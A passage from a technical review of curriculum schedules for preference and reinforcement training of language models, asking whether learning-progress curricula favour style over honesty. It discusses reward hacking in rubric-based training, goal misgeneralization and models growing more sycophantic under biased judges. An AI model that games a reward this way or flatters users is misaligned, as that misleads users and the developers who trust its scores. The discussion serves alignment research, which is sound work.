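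The order of mastery may partly reflect how they measured it. They measured mastery of complexity only on pairs with clear preferences. If the loss falls fastest on those pairs, mastery of complexity will rise first however well the model understands the prompts. Either way, the finding suggests that pairs with closely matched responses take longer to learn, and the honesty pair could be one of them. But pairs can be ambiguous for reasons that have nothing to do with values. In the paper's example of an ambiguous pair, both answers are largely correct and the preferred one is slightly more concise.

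DECOPO's main result is a length-controlled win rate of 42.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.2% for a diagonal route and 35.8% for ordinary DPO. When both kinds of difficulty had to share a single pace, the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test with a ten-point scale, fell from 7.68 to 7.45. The gains again included reasoning, programming and mathematics, and none of the tests focused on honesty.

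It is also unclear whether DECOPO ever reaches the hardest pairs. Mastery is always below 1, so each pace rises by less than 0.6 per pass and stays below 2.2 during the third and last pass. The hardest level opens only at 3. By this arithmetic, five of the nine cells never open, and DECOPO filters out more than half of the data. The reported rise to 2.4 within the first 30% of training is impossible under the same settings, so the procedure the researchers used must have differed from the published one. They warn that a pace that rises too slowly "effectively discards hard data samples."

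### Whether the order itself helps

Training in stages changes several things at once, so a gain over ordinary DPO doesn't prove that the order caused it. In the dual-difficulty study, Li and colleagues tested the effect of order by assigning pairs to the nine stages at random while still updating the reference model. With random assignment, the win rate on Arena-Hard was 34.5%, slightly below ordinary DPO's, so the benefit in their experiments came from sorting by difficulty.

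Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, also ran a curriculum backwards. They trained reward models on pairs of responses, and made the pairs differently for each level of difficulty. For easy pairs, they instructed a language model to write one good response and one bad one. For medium pairs, they combined a response written with such an instruction and one written without. For hard pairs, they sampled both responses without such instructions and had a larger model choose the better one. They then used each reward model to train a language model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those it gave before this training.

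On harmlessness, the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model won 93% of comparisons when the reward model had trained from easy to hard, 86% when the stages were shuffled, and 80% when they ran from hard to easy. For a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 92%, 85% and 82%. The ranking was the same for helpfulness and summarization. All three orders used the same kinds of pairs in the same amounts.

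The reward models that ended with easy pairs did worst, so the latest stage may have had more influence than the earliest in these runs. This fits a simple account in which a reward model partly forgets its early training. It counts against the idea that early reliance on easy features is hard to undo. If that were so, the models that began with easy pairs should have depended most on what those pairs taught.

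But the hard pairs consisted of ordinary, uninstructed responses, the kind that a reward model has to score during reinforcement learning. Finishing with them may have helped because they were relevant, regardless of their difficulty. The study also did not compare its schedule with training on all the pairs mixed at random. Shuffling whole stages is not equivalent, since a shuffled schedule can still end with a long run of easy pairs.

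The easy pairs in this study may well teach tone. In an example about a neighbor's loud music, the harmless response expresses sympathy and the harmful one swears. Even so, reward models trained from easy to hard were more accurate than conventionally trained ones on summaries that human annotators had found hard to compare. Starting with obvious contrasts did not stop the models from learning less obvious ones, although the hard comparisons were about summary quality, not honesty or harm.

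### Pairs with the smallest quality gaps

A model can learn little from the hardest pairs even when the schedule reaches them. DPO rewards the model only for making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, so training can lower the probability of both as long as the rejected one's falls faster. Pang and colleagues, who define hard pairs by a small gap in ratings, point out that this often happens when the two responses are similar. It could happen with the honesty pair, whose responses have the same length and tone.

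Pang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B on three samples of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with large, medium and small rating gaps. The smaller the gap, the more slowly the loss fell and the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2. When they used the whole dataset, sorting the pairs from easy to hard gave better results than random order.

The MixDPO schedule runs DPO on pairs with larger rating gaps, from easy to hard, then switches to supervised fine-tuning for the hardest pairs, the 7,387 with the smallest gaps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the chosen response and doesn't use the rejected one, so the probability of the chosen response cannot fall as a side effect of lowering the probability of the rejected one.

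MixDPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO and 8.9% for Gao and colleagues' filtering method. Hard pairs can therefore be useful even when DPO makes poor use of them. If the same is true of value-laden pairs, a curriculum that samples them more often would not be enough to fix the problem.

However, this result depended on the benchmark and on how MixDPO was set up. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO's win rate was 16.6%, lower than ordinary DPO's 20.4%. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell below ordinary DPO's when the researchers used supervised fine-tuning for 18,653 pairs instead of 7,387 (6.5%), and when they ranked difficulty by the gap in a reward model's scores (7.1%) or by the distance between the two responses' embeddings (8.8%).

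Part of the reason is that measures of difficulty don't always agree. As expected, pairs with a large rating gap tended to have a large gap in reward-model scores and a low DPO loss. But their embeddings tended to be closer together, which Pang and colleagues attribute to the embedding model they used. A curriculum that counted widely separated embeddings as easy would order these pairs quite differently from one based on ratings.

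Supervised fine-tuning also discards information that matters for values. On the honesty pair, it would teach the model to write the honest response, but not that the false compliment was worse. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, were 2 points higher than with ordinary DPO for LLaMA and 1 point lower for Mistral, so they show no clear effect on honesty.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

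The last column of the table gives each experiment's result without the curriculum, then with it. Win rates from different rows are not comparable because the studies used different judges and opponents.

| Method | What makes a pair hard | Schedule | Size of models | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curri-DPO, as rerun by Kumar and colleagues | Model's answer resembles the unsafe response | Three stages | 8 to 9 billion | Harmful responses | 23.5%, 19.1% |
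| Staged-Competence | Model's answer resembles the unsafe response | Three stages with growing pools | 8 to 9 billion | Harmful responses | 23.5%, 9.9% |
| Curriculum-RLAIF | Neither response came from instructions to be good or bad | Four stages | 8 billion | Win rate on harmlessness | 88%, 93% |
| Dual-difficulty, best fixed route | Complex prompt, small rating gap | Nine cells in turn | 8 billion | Arena-Hard win rate | 35.2%, 41.2% |
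| DECOPO | Complex prompt, small rating gap | Cells open as mastery grows | 7 billion | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 35.8%, 42.3% |
| MixDPO | Small rating gap | DPO, then supervised fine-tuning | 8 billion | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 9.4%, 14.4% |

Length-controlled win rates adjust for response length, but a judge may still reward other surface features such as lists, confidence or flattery. The safety tests measure something that matters for alignment, but they do not compare a plain, safe response with a polished, harmful one. A curriculum that made a model more sycophantic could raise its scores on the chat tests and leave its safety scores unchanged.

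GSP-Curri-DPO, a self-paced version of the dual-difficulty curriculum, is the only one of the schedules that chooses what to train on next by learning progress. After each stage, the algorithm measures how far the loss has fallen on held-out pairs from each unused cell, and it trains next on the cell with the largest fall. The model has not trained on any of these cells, so the signal measures how much the previous stage helped with them. How early a cell of honesty pairs came would depend on how much training on other pairs had improved the model's judgment of honesty.

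On UltraFeedback, this rule produced nearly the same order as the best diagonal route. Their rank correlation was 0.82, so the two orders agreed about 91% of the time on which of two cells came first. This is the best available evidence that, in preference data, a curriculum that follows the fall in loss starts with easy pairs. The easy pairs had simple prompts and clear preferences, but Li and colleagues did not examine whether length or tone cues were also common in them.

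The self-paced version won 41.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 41.2% for the best fixed order, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. Pacing training by learning progress therefore did no visible harm to general chat quality, but it improved little on a good fixed order.

The selection rule chooses only from unused cells, so training eventually reaches even the hardest one. A bandit sampler like that of Graves and colleagues has no such restriction, so it would be more likely to neglect honesty pairs.

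No known study has run such a sampler on buckets of preference pairs and tested the resulting model on cases where style and values conflict. GSP-Curri-DPO could provide this test with fairly small changes. Researchers would have to let the algorithm return to buckets or skip them, separate the length pairs from the honesty pairs, and compare the result with random sampling on cases where the honest response is shorter and plainer.

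## Learning-progress schedules in reinforcement learning of language models

Learning-progress curricula are more widely used in reinforcement learning than in training on preference pairs. In reinforcement learning, a curriculum can use the scores of the model's own answers to decide which prompts, or which qualities of an answer, should count for more. Most published tests cover mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers, so the results may not carry over to values. The closest test on open-ended requests used a method called SPARD, which gives more weight to whatever is improving fastest. Its advantage during training was largest in structure, tone and fluency.

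### Measuring progress without the loss

The language-model methods below mostly build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often four or eight, and a checker or judge gives each one a reward. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

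The loss says little about progress here. The advantages in a group average zero, so the main term of the loss is about zero before every update, however good the model has become. Curricula use other signals instead:

- **Change in pass rate** is how much more often the model succeeds at a task than it used to. It measures progress directly, but the model has to attempt the same task repeatedly.
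- **Spread of rewards** is how much the answers to one prompt differ in reward. If they all get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.
- **Size of the update** is often the average advantage, ignoring signs. For pass-or-fail rewards, it is largest when half of the answers pass.

Spread and update size can both be high even when the model is not improving.

### Formatting against honesty

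Suppose a judge checks answers against two yes-or-no criteria, one for clear formatting and one for honestly pointing out the flaw in a user's story. If the model meets a criterion with probability p, its score on that criterion has variance p(1 − p). If it meets the formatting criterion half the time and the honesty criterion 2% of the time, the variances are 0.25 and 0.0196, so the formatting variance is about 13 times as large.

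| Chance of meeting the criterion | Variance | Groups of eight whose scores differ | Relative speed of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 15% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% | 21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | 163 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 15% | 1 |

The last column assumes that a single parameter sets the log-odds of meeting the criterion and that training follows the plain gradient of the expected reward. The probability then rises at a rate proportional to the square of the variance. The gap would therefore be 163 to 1 for a curriculum that follows the change in pass rate, compared with 13 to 1 for one that follows variance.

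Adding the criteria into one reward gives formatting most of the influence. *CoCA* (2026) points out that an answer's advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, splits exactly into one part per criterion. Each part is the criterion's weight times how far the answer's score on that criterion is above or below the group average. For example, with equal weights, a group of eight might contain four answers that are well formatted but dishonest, one that is honest but plain, and three that are neither honest nor well formatted. The honest answer and each of the four formatted ones get an advantage of +0.375, so formatting without honesty receives four times as much total advantage. In addition, 85% of groups contain no honest answer.

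GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not change this balance, because it rescales the total reward. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) instead rescales each criterion separately and ignores those whose scores barely vary within a group. In this example, that would cut formatting's lead from 13:1 to about 7:1. The remaining lead comes from groups with no honest answers.

The lead disappears once the model formats 98% of its answers well, because formatting then offers no more variance than honesty did at 2%.

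### SPARD

In *SPARD*, Zhi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights of several rewards and of different kinds of data. They trained models on 5,760 real user requests, sorted into code, knowledge questions, text transformation and creative writing. A language model judged every answer on eight dimensions: correctness, relevance, detail, fluency, logic, instruction following, structure and tone. These don't include honesty or harm, although correctness overlaps with honesty about facts.

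SPARD keeps a running average μ and a running standard deviation σ for each dimension's scores. Its measure of progress is

Q = (μ − 0.1σ) now − (μ − 0.1σ) before

so a rise in the average counts for less if the scores also become more erratic. The eight weights start out equal. Every four training steps, the algorithm multiplies each weight by exp(3Q) and rescales all of them to add up to 1.

A dimension's share of the weight grows only if its Q is above a weighted average of all eight, so even a steadily improving dimension loses share when the others improve faster. The rule can also reinforce itself, because a dimension with more weight tends to improve faster. Unlike the bandit method of Graves and colleagues, the rule guarantees no minimum share.

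How far the weights drift depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose tone and honesty were the only two dimensions, scores ranged from 0 to 1, and the Q values over the whole run added up to 0.2 for tone and 0.02 for honesty. Tone would end with 63% of the weight and honesty with 37%. If the judge scored the same answers out of ten, both sums would be ten times as large, and honesty would end with less than 0.5% of the weight.

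SPARD's weights depend on accumulated as well as recent progress. If tone improved early and then stopped, it would keep its larger weight until honesty had accumulated as much progress. SPARD is therefore slower to shift weight away from a dimension that has stopped improving than a sampler that uses only the latest gains.

SPARD weights data by how much the scores on each dimension vary among answers to the same prompt. Types of data whose scores vary widely on the currently favored dimensions get more weight in the loss. In the reported runs, text transformation had the highest weight at first, code peaked early and then declined, and knowledge questions and creative writing rose later, so the curriculum shifted toward the more subjective tasks.

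The table gives average scores on seven tests of instruction following, science, coding, writing and chat.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 46.1 | 60.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.5 | 49.6 |
| DPO | 47.6 | 61.2 |
| GRPO with a learned reward model | 47.1 | 61.2 |
| GRPO with one overall score from the judge | 45.6 | 61.7 |
| GRPO with eight equally weighted scores | 48.5 | 62.2 |
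| SPARD | 50.0 | 63.7 |

The fairest comparison is with eight equal weights, which SPARD beat by about 1.5 points. Its largest gains on any single test were 3.0 and 2.5 points in graduate-level science, so the benefit was not confined to style. But that test has only 198 questions, so the gains amount to about six and five questions.

The method's progress-based reward weights mainly improved results where style matters most. When Zhi and colleagues switched them off, creative writing and chat scores fell by 1.1 to 1.5 points. Coding hardly changed, and the science score fell slightly for one model and rose for the other. Switching off the data weights instead lowered scores in science, instruction following and coding by about 2 points.

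Scores during training fit this pattern. Compared with equal weights, SPARD improved structure, tone and fluency the most, and these are the surface features that learning-progress curricula might favor. The finding is only suggestive, because the other five dimensions did not get worse and no test measured honesty. Zhi and colleagues warn that a judge's biases can lead a model to overfit to preferred styles and tones. They add that SPARD does not remove this risk and makes learning from such signals more efficient.

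### Weighting problems by pass rate

LPPO, a method for mathematics that Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Data-Centric to Sample-Centric*, treats stalled material more gently. It tracks a smoothed pass rate for every problem, and the change Δ since the previous pass through the data sets the problem's weight:

weight = σ(8Δ) + 0.5

Here σ is the sigmoid function. A problem has a weight of 1 if its pass rate has not changed, 1.19 if the rate rose by 10 percentage points, and 0.81 if it fell by 10 points. No weight can drop below 0.5.

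Under this rule, an honesty problem would keep its normal weight if the model was stuck on it. If the model was getting worse at the problem, it would lose weight just when the model might need more practice on it. The curriculum of Matiisen and colleagues would instead give that problem more weight.

Progress weighting raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics tests from 44.3% to 46.8%. Nearly nine-tenths of that gain came from solving two more problems in each of two 30-problem contests. Reversing LPPO's weights led to lower rewards during training, which suggests that the direction of the weighting mattered.

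Progress weighting cannot help with a problem the model never solves, because the problem's pass rate stays at zero. For those problems, LPPO gives the model the first 30% to 80% of an expert's solution to complete. These hints raised the average to 48.8%. A developer could try something similar with honesty by giving the model the opening of a candid answer, but Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics, which they list as a limitation.

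### Adding transfer between domains

A domain from which a model is learning quickly may teach it little that is useful elsewhere. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, built a bandit that takes this into account. It chooses among six domains: mathematics, code generation, logic, program simulation, tables and science. A domain's value is

0.2 · learnability + 0.8 · transferability

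Learnability is the average size of the advantages, adjusted for how large they have recently been. To measure transferability, the algorithm keeps a compressed running average of each domain's gradient and uses cosine similarity to compare its direction with those of the other five. When the similarity is high, a training step on that domain should also reduce the loss on the others.

A bandit that used learnability alone was drawing roughly half of its batches from science by about step 60, and science remained its most sampled domain. With the combined signal, the bandit favored science only briefly and then shifted toward tables, which had the highest transferability.

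| Sampling rule | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.8% | 29.2% |
| Mathematics first, then the rest | 32.0% | 29.7% |
| Bandit with learnability only | 32.1% | 28.5% |
| Bandit with learnability and transferability | 33.9% | 31.3% |

These are average accuracies across the six domains. Prioritizing learnability alone gave almost no benefit over random sampling on one model and did slightly worse on the other. This is good evidence that selecting data by a progress-type signal can focus training too much on one kind of data, though the neglected domains here were other reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

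Adding transfer to the schedule would not necessarily protect honesty. Mathematics and code had the lowest transferability, and the bandit sampled them less. Both still improved, which Yang and colleagues attribute to general skills learned in other domains. If training on honesty moved the model in a direction unrelated to the other domains, honesty would also have low transferability and get less training, and it might not benefit from skills learned elsewhere. Measuring each domain's alignment with honesty in particular would avoid this problem, but nobody has tested it.

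### Users whose preferences are hard to reach

An accurate reward model does not guarantee that a language model will learn the behavior being rewarded. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) cites work by Razin and colleagues in which a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give reinforcement learning almost no signal to learn from. The honesty criterion at 2% has this problem, since nearly all of the model's answers get the same score.

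Kim and Choi argue that this can create a new underserved group: people whose preferences a reward model captures well but training cannot reach. They also see a way out in the diversity of preferences, because a policy trained for one user can be a better starting point for another. Their method, CurriPO, saves every policy it trains and scores each one with every user's reward model. It then goes through three steps:

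1. It keeps only users within reach, meaning that some saved policy already does better for them than 60% of a pool of recorded behavior.
2. Among these, it picks the user who is currently served worst.
3. It trains a new policy for that user, starting from the saved policy that suits that user best.

This is nearly the reverse of SPARD's rule, since the next target is the one furthest behind, as long as it is within reach.

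The CurriPO experiments used simulated robots and scripted users who preferred particular speeds, heights or levels of energy use. With 100 users who differed only in the speed they wanted, average satisfaction was 0.51 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.35 for the best alternative. Most of the gain came from users whom ordinary training served badly. For one user who wanted a very fast robot, ordinary training left satisfaction at 0.001 even when run eight times as long. Choosing the order at random sharply reduced satisfaction for such users, so the order itself mattered.

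The experiment is very different from training a language model. Speeds lie on a line, so there is always an intermediate user between slow and fast. Values may sometimes work this way. For example, a user who wants gentle criticism could be a stepping stone toward one who wants blunt criticism. It is less clear what would lie between a preference for long answers and a preference for honest ones. CurriPO also ends with many policies and gives each user the most suitable one, whereas a developer usually wants a single model that reflects all of these values.

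### Which rubric criteria improve first

Rubrics allow a closer look at what a model learns from open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and a language model judges which of them an answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) divides the criteria into two broad types. Presence criteria require something to be in the answer, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Absence criteria require the judge to verify that a claim is true or that something undesirable is missing.

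| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

In a medical training run with an accurate judge, graders using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same graders preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers also became longer, as they often do in reinforcement learning.

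This pattern is worrying for honesty, but it has an obvious alternative explanation. Absence criteria carried less than a tenth of the weight, so training put little pressure on the model to improve on them, even if they were easy to learn. Presence criteria are also not all superficial, since many require relevant facts. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and the weights in their runs were fixed.

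A progress-based schedule would have widened the imbalance. If SPARD's rule had been applied to each of these two types as a whole, with the gains in the table as the accumulated Q values, the absence criteria's share of the combined weight would have fallen from 8.7% to about 5.4%.

A smaller experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) gives more direct evidence about which criteria improve first. At the model's best checkpoint, halfway through a 50-step run, criteria about style, phrasing and format had improved the most, while some about content and facts remained unresolved. But the researchers sorted the criteria by keyword and used only four groups of answers per checkpoint. The overall improvement was only 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a check with a different judge was inconclusive. Answers were a third shorter by that point, so the gains in style did not come from padding.

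Easy criteria eventually stop affecting what the model learns, even under fixed weights. *RARE* (2026) recorded when all eight answers in a group first received full credit on each of its original criteria, so that the criterion no longer distinguished between them. The number of such criteria grew during training, especially in the later stages. The model can then learn from criteria on which the answers still differ, but a criterion that all eight answers fail is just as uninformative as one they all pass.

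The order in which criteria improve also depends on the weights. *Focal Reward* (2026) gives more weight to criteria that the model often fails, and the criteria with the most room for improvement improved the most. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria but replaces the usual sum of points with a statistical estimate of overall quality. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised results by 1.7 points overall and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard and very hard medical and science criteria. Summing points had evidently left some of the training signal from the hard criteria unused.

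The timing of a criterion's emphasis can matter as much as its strength. *MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites criteria and shifts their weights during training to match the model's current mistakes. On a difficult set of medical conversations, this raised the score from 8.8 to 13.0, while training with the final rubric from the start reached only 9.0.

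## Changing the signal, the data or the loss

A developer who wants the efficiency of a learning-progress curriculum without neglecting honesty can change the progress signal, the data or the loss. Changing the signal affects which data the curriculum favors, and changing the data or the loss affects how much a model gains by learning length and tone. Researchers have tested several of these remedies on language models, but always with data in ordinary order, so we can only infer how they would work with a curriculum.

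### Measuring progress on honesty pairs

Target prediction gain measures progress on a separate set of pairs chosen by the developer. To protect honesty, that set would contain honesty pairs with trusted labels, and the two responses in each pair would match in length and format.

Matching the target responses in style is essential. In the earlier two-bucket example, the pairs in A differ only in style and those in B only in value. Suppose the chosen response in every target pair has 0.5 more units of value but also 2 more units of style. On the first step, training on A lowers the target loss by 0.6 per unit of step size, while training on B lowers it by 0.0625. The curriculum would favor style by almost ten to one, even though the target loss is meant to measure progress on honesty. If the target responses match in style, A scores zero and B still scores 0.0625.

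Such small gains are hard to measure. At a step size of 0.01, one step on B lowers the target loss from 0.6931 to 0.6925. If only 60% of B's labels follow the value feature, the drop is a fifth as large. A batch then needs about 24 pairs for the average gain to equal its random variation. A real model has many more parameters, which add more noise.

Target progress also tends to start near zero. Moya and colleagues show that the first DPO update changes each feature's weight in proportion to that feature's average difference between chosen and rejected responses. Only the value part of this update affects style-matched target pairs, and that part is tiny if few training pairs differ in honesty or if their labels conflict. The bandit algorithm of Graves and colleagues would make this worse, because it rescales gains so that the top fifth get the full reward even when all of them are noise.

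A developer could train on several batches from one bucket before each measurement, or sample at random until the target loss starts to move. Measuring the loss on a target batch before and after every training step can also increase computation by as much as two-thirds, since a forward pass takes at most a third of the computation of a training step on an equally large batch. Reusing one target batch halves this increase, but the curriculum may then favor data that suits the quirks of that batch.

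A balanced target set might work better than a matched one, which keeps bucket A's score at zero however much the model relies on style. In a balanced set, the honest response would have more style in half of the pairs and less in the other half. Bucket A would still score zero at first, but once the style weight reached 0.37, training on A would raise the target loss by about 0.09 per unit of step size, and the curriculum would shift away from style.

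### Reducible holdout loss

Another signal avoids the weak start. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, trained a small model on held-out data and then scored each training example by

current model's loss − small model's loss

At each step, the method draws a large batch at random and trains on the examples with the highest scores. An example that the current model has already learned scores low because its loss is low. A mislabeled example scores low because the small model also fails to predict its label. On Clothing-1M, a set of a million web images with many wrong labels, the method needed 18 times fewer training steps than random sampling and ended with 2% higher accuracy, even though the small model trained for 37 times fewer steps than the main models and was only 62% accurate.

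For preference training, the developer could train the small model on trusted honesty pairs matched for style. Suppose its loss is 0.3 on the honesty pair and 0.69 on the length pair, since the matched pairs carry no information about length. At the start of DPO the current loss on both is 0.69, so the honesty pair scores 0.39 and the length pair scores zero, which makes the signal useful from the first step.

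If the small model instead learns from ordinary preference data, it may pick up the length heuristic and give the length pair the higher score. If the small model cannot judge honesty, its high loss on good honesty pairs would make them look mislabeled. The method is also designed to skip outliers, which may include pairs that break a common shortcut. Scoring a large batch ten times the size of the training batch takes about 3.3 times as much computation as the training step, although extra machines can do it in parallel. The experiments covered images and two language-classification tasks, not preference pairs.

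### Minimum shares and worst groups

The simplest protection is to raise each bucket's minimum share of draws. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.5 in the algorithm of Graves and colleagues would guarantee an honesty bucket half of the draws it gets under uniform sampling, but it would also make half of all draws random. DECOPO's separate paces for complexity and ambiguity have a similar purpose. A minimum share ensures that the model trains on honesty pairs, but it doesn't make their labels clearer, and it protects honesty only if the developer has put honesty pairs in their own buckets.

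A more aggressive rule gives extra weight to whichever group the model serves worst. One reason to consider it is that in *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), when annotators in the training data disagreed, DPO raised the margins on majority preferences while the margins on minority preferences stayed negative and got worse.

Such methods require each pair to be annotated with its group. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) points out that these annotations are often hard to get for preference data. Pairs are easy to group by whether the longer response won, but someone has to read them to tell whether honesty decided the label.

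Noisy labels can also mislead a rule that favors the group with the highest loss. If annotators in a group agree only 60% of the time, no model can bring the average loss there below 0.67, while the loss on a cleanly labeled honesty group might fall to 0.1. The rule would then favor the noisy group permanently. It should instead use the gap between the current loss and the lowest achievable loss.

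### Seeking out cases where a shortcut fails

Reinforcement learning researchers call that kind of gap regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses it to build curricula that find rare cases in which pursuing a proxy goal leads to different behavior from pursuing the intended goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains capable in new situations but acts on the proxy. In one example, a mouse in a maze should reach a piece of cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. An agent that always goes to the corner does well in nearly every training maze.

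They proved that ordinary training allows this failure when the cases that expose it are rare enough. If returns run from 0 to 1 and going to the corner is the wrong choice in a fraction α of mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner falls short of the best average return by at most α. Training that stops once the agent is within ε of the best average return can therefore stop with this agent whenever α is no larger than ε.

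Minimax regret training instead minimizes the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible return and its own, on the worst possible mix of mazes. An adversary looks for the mazes where this gap is largest, and a corner-seeking agent falls short exactly when the cheese is not in the corner. An agent within ε of this objective's optimum is also within ε of the best return on any mix of mazes.

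The experiments partly supported this. With random sampling, the agent misgeneralized unless the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of training mazes. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. In a harder game with keys and chests, however, one regret-based method did worse than random sampling. It used the highest return the agent had achieved as its estimate of the best possible return. Because the agent seldom did well by luck in the telling cases, the method underestimated the best possible return there and neglected them. When given the true best return, the same method did well in every game, as long as some telling cases existed.

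In preference data, the important test cases are pairs in which the honest response is the plainer one. A regret-based curriculum would seek these out, so a curriculum can adapt to the model without favoring easy material. But the keys-and-chests failure would carry over. If a model has never ranked such pairs correctly, an estimate based on its own record would show no room for improvement, and a learning-progress signal would miss the pairs for the same reason. Reducible holdout loss gets its estimate from a second model, which helps if that model can judge honesty.

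Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in cases that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. Human labels may be least reliable in those cases, since a warm but false compliment can win over annotators as well as models. All their experiments used small grid worlds.

### Tie training

Changing the data can reduce how much a model gains from style. Length balancing does this by removing pairs, which lowered accuracy considerably in experiments by Singhal and colleagues. Moya and colleagues instead use tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. They label one response in each pair as chosen by coin flip, then train on the ties as ordinary pairs with the same DPO loss.

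Random labels might seem to teach nothing, but they penalize any margin between the two responses. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss on a tie with margin m is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

which is lowest at m = 0. In bucket A, the model settles at a style weight of 0.69, where a tie with a style difference of 2 has a margin of 1.39. A label that favors the more styled response pushes the weight up by 0.4, while the opposite label pushes it down by 1.6, so the average push is −0.6. If ties make up 30% of the pairs that affect the style weight, it settles at 0.45 instead.

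Larger style differences make ties more effective. In the linear theory of Moya and colleagues, if ties make up a fraction t of the data and their squared style differences are R times those of ordinary pairs, the remaining weight on style is at most

(1 − t) / (1 − t + tR)

of what it was. With 30% ties, that is 70% when R is 1 and 32% when R is 5.

They tested tie training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the invented hotel choices described earlier, in which details such as lobby size correlated with quality during training but did not affect quality.

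| Correlation at test time | Ordinary DPO | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92% | 92% |
| Absent | 74% | 83% |
| Reversed | 64% | 87% |

The model scored no worse on familiar data. It scored higher in the reversed test than in the absent one, which may mean that it had begun to penalize the irrelevant details slightly, though the two sets of questions could also differ in difficulty. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, replacing a quarter of the data with ties raised accuracy under a reversed correlation from about 25% to 70%.

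The method's weakness is that someone has to judge whether the responses are equally good. Near-ties are good enough, and the hotel experiment used them. But if a hurried annotator calls the two responses in the honesty pair a tie, training on that pair with random labels pushes the model toward indifference between true and false compliments. Editing a response to create a tie is safer than asking people which responses look equally good. A developer can add headings or cut repetition, then check that the content hasn't changed. Even then, ties between responses of different lengths will weaken the model's preference for longer ones where users want detail.

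A learning-progress curriculum that uses prediction gain would overrate a bucket of ties because their labels are random. With self-prediction gain, a tie bucket scores zero at first and 0.36 once the style weight reaches 0.69, so the curriculum would sample more ties when the model relied on style. A developer using prediction gain could include each tie in the batch with both labels, which cancels the noise from the random labels, or could add ties at a fixed rate outside the curriculum.

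### Choosing which ties to use

Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already scores its two responses equally. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model on the ordinary pairs, measures its margin on every candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction. It then trains a new model from the original starting point on both the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

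Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the expected benefit of a tie with margin m is proportional to m · tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 2 should therefore help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. They also tried a more exact score, which uses gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate each tie's effect on the trained model. The margin rule, which needs only forward passes, did about as well as this score on hotels and better on a task with emojis.

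The emoji task comes close to a conflict between style and values. The researchers took pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, always treated the safe response as preferred, and inserted emojis into both responses. The safe response usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. They made ties by pairing a safe response with a copy of itself without emojis.

| Accuracy with 500 ties, correlation reversed | Ties picked at random | Ties with the largest margins |
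|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Training on 300 ties chosen by the largest-margin rule for hotels, and 500 for emojis, worked better than training on 750 chosen at random. But even the better emoji model preferred the unsafe response in almost a third of the test pairs. The method also requires training twice, and its advantage shrinks as the selection approaches the whole pool.

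Selecting by margin would be risky when the ties are pairs that annotators judged to be equal. A model may have a large margin on such a pair because it has detected a real difference in honesty that the annotator missed, and the rule would select those pairs. Moya and colleagues largely avoided this problem by creating their ties through edits.

### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, look for ties already present in the data. To train a model to recall facts it had learned from a set of texts, they used the correct answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Most of the model's answers were correct and differed from the chosen ones only in style, but ordinary DPO would still lower their probability.

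Their method asks another language model whether each rejected answer agrees with the chosen one on the facts. Pairs with a factual difference keep their labels. Pairs without one have their labels reversed and receive the weight

w = p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of pairs with a factual difference. If every chosen response differs from its rejected one in style by the same amount, the total push toward that style at the start of training is p − (1 − p)w, which is zero.

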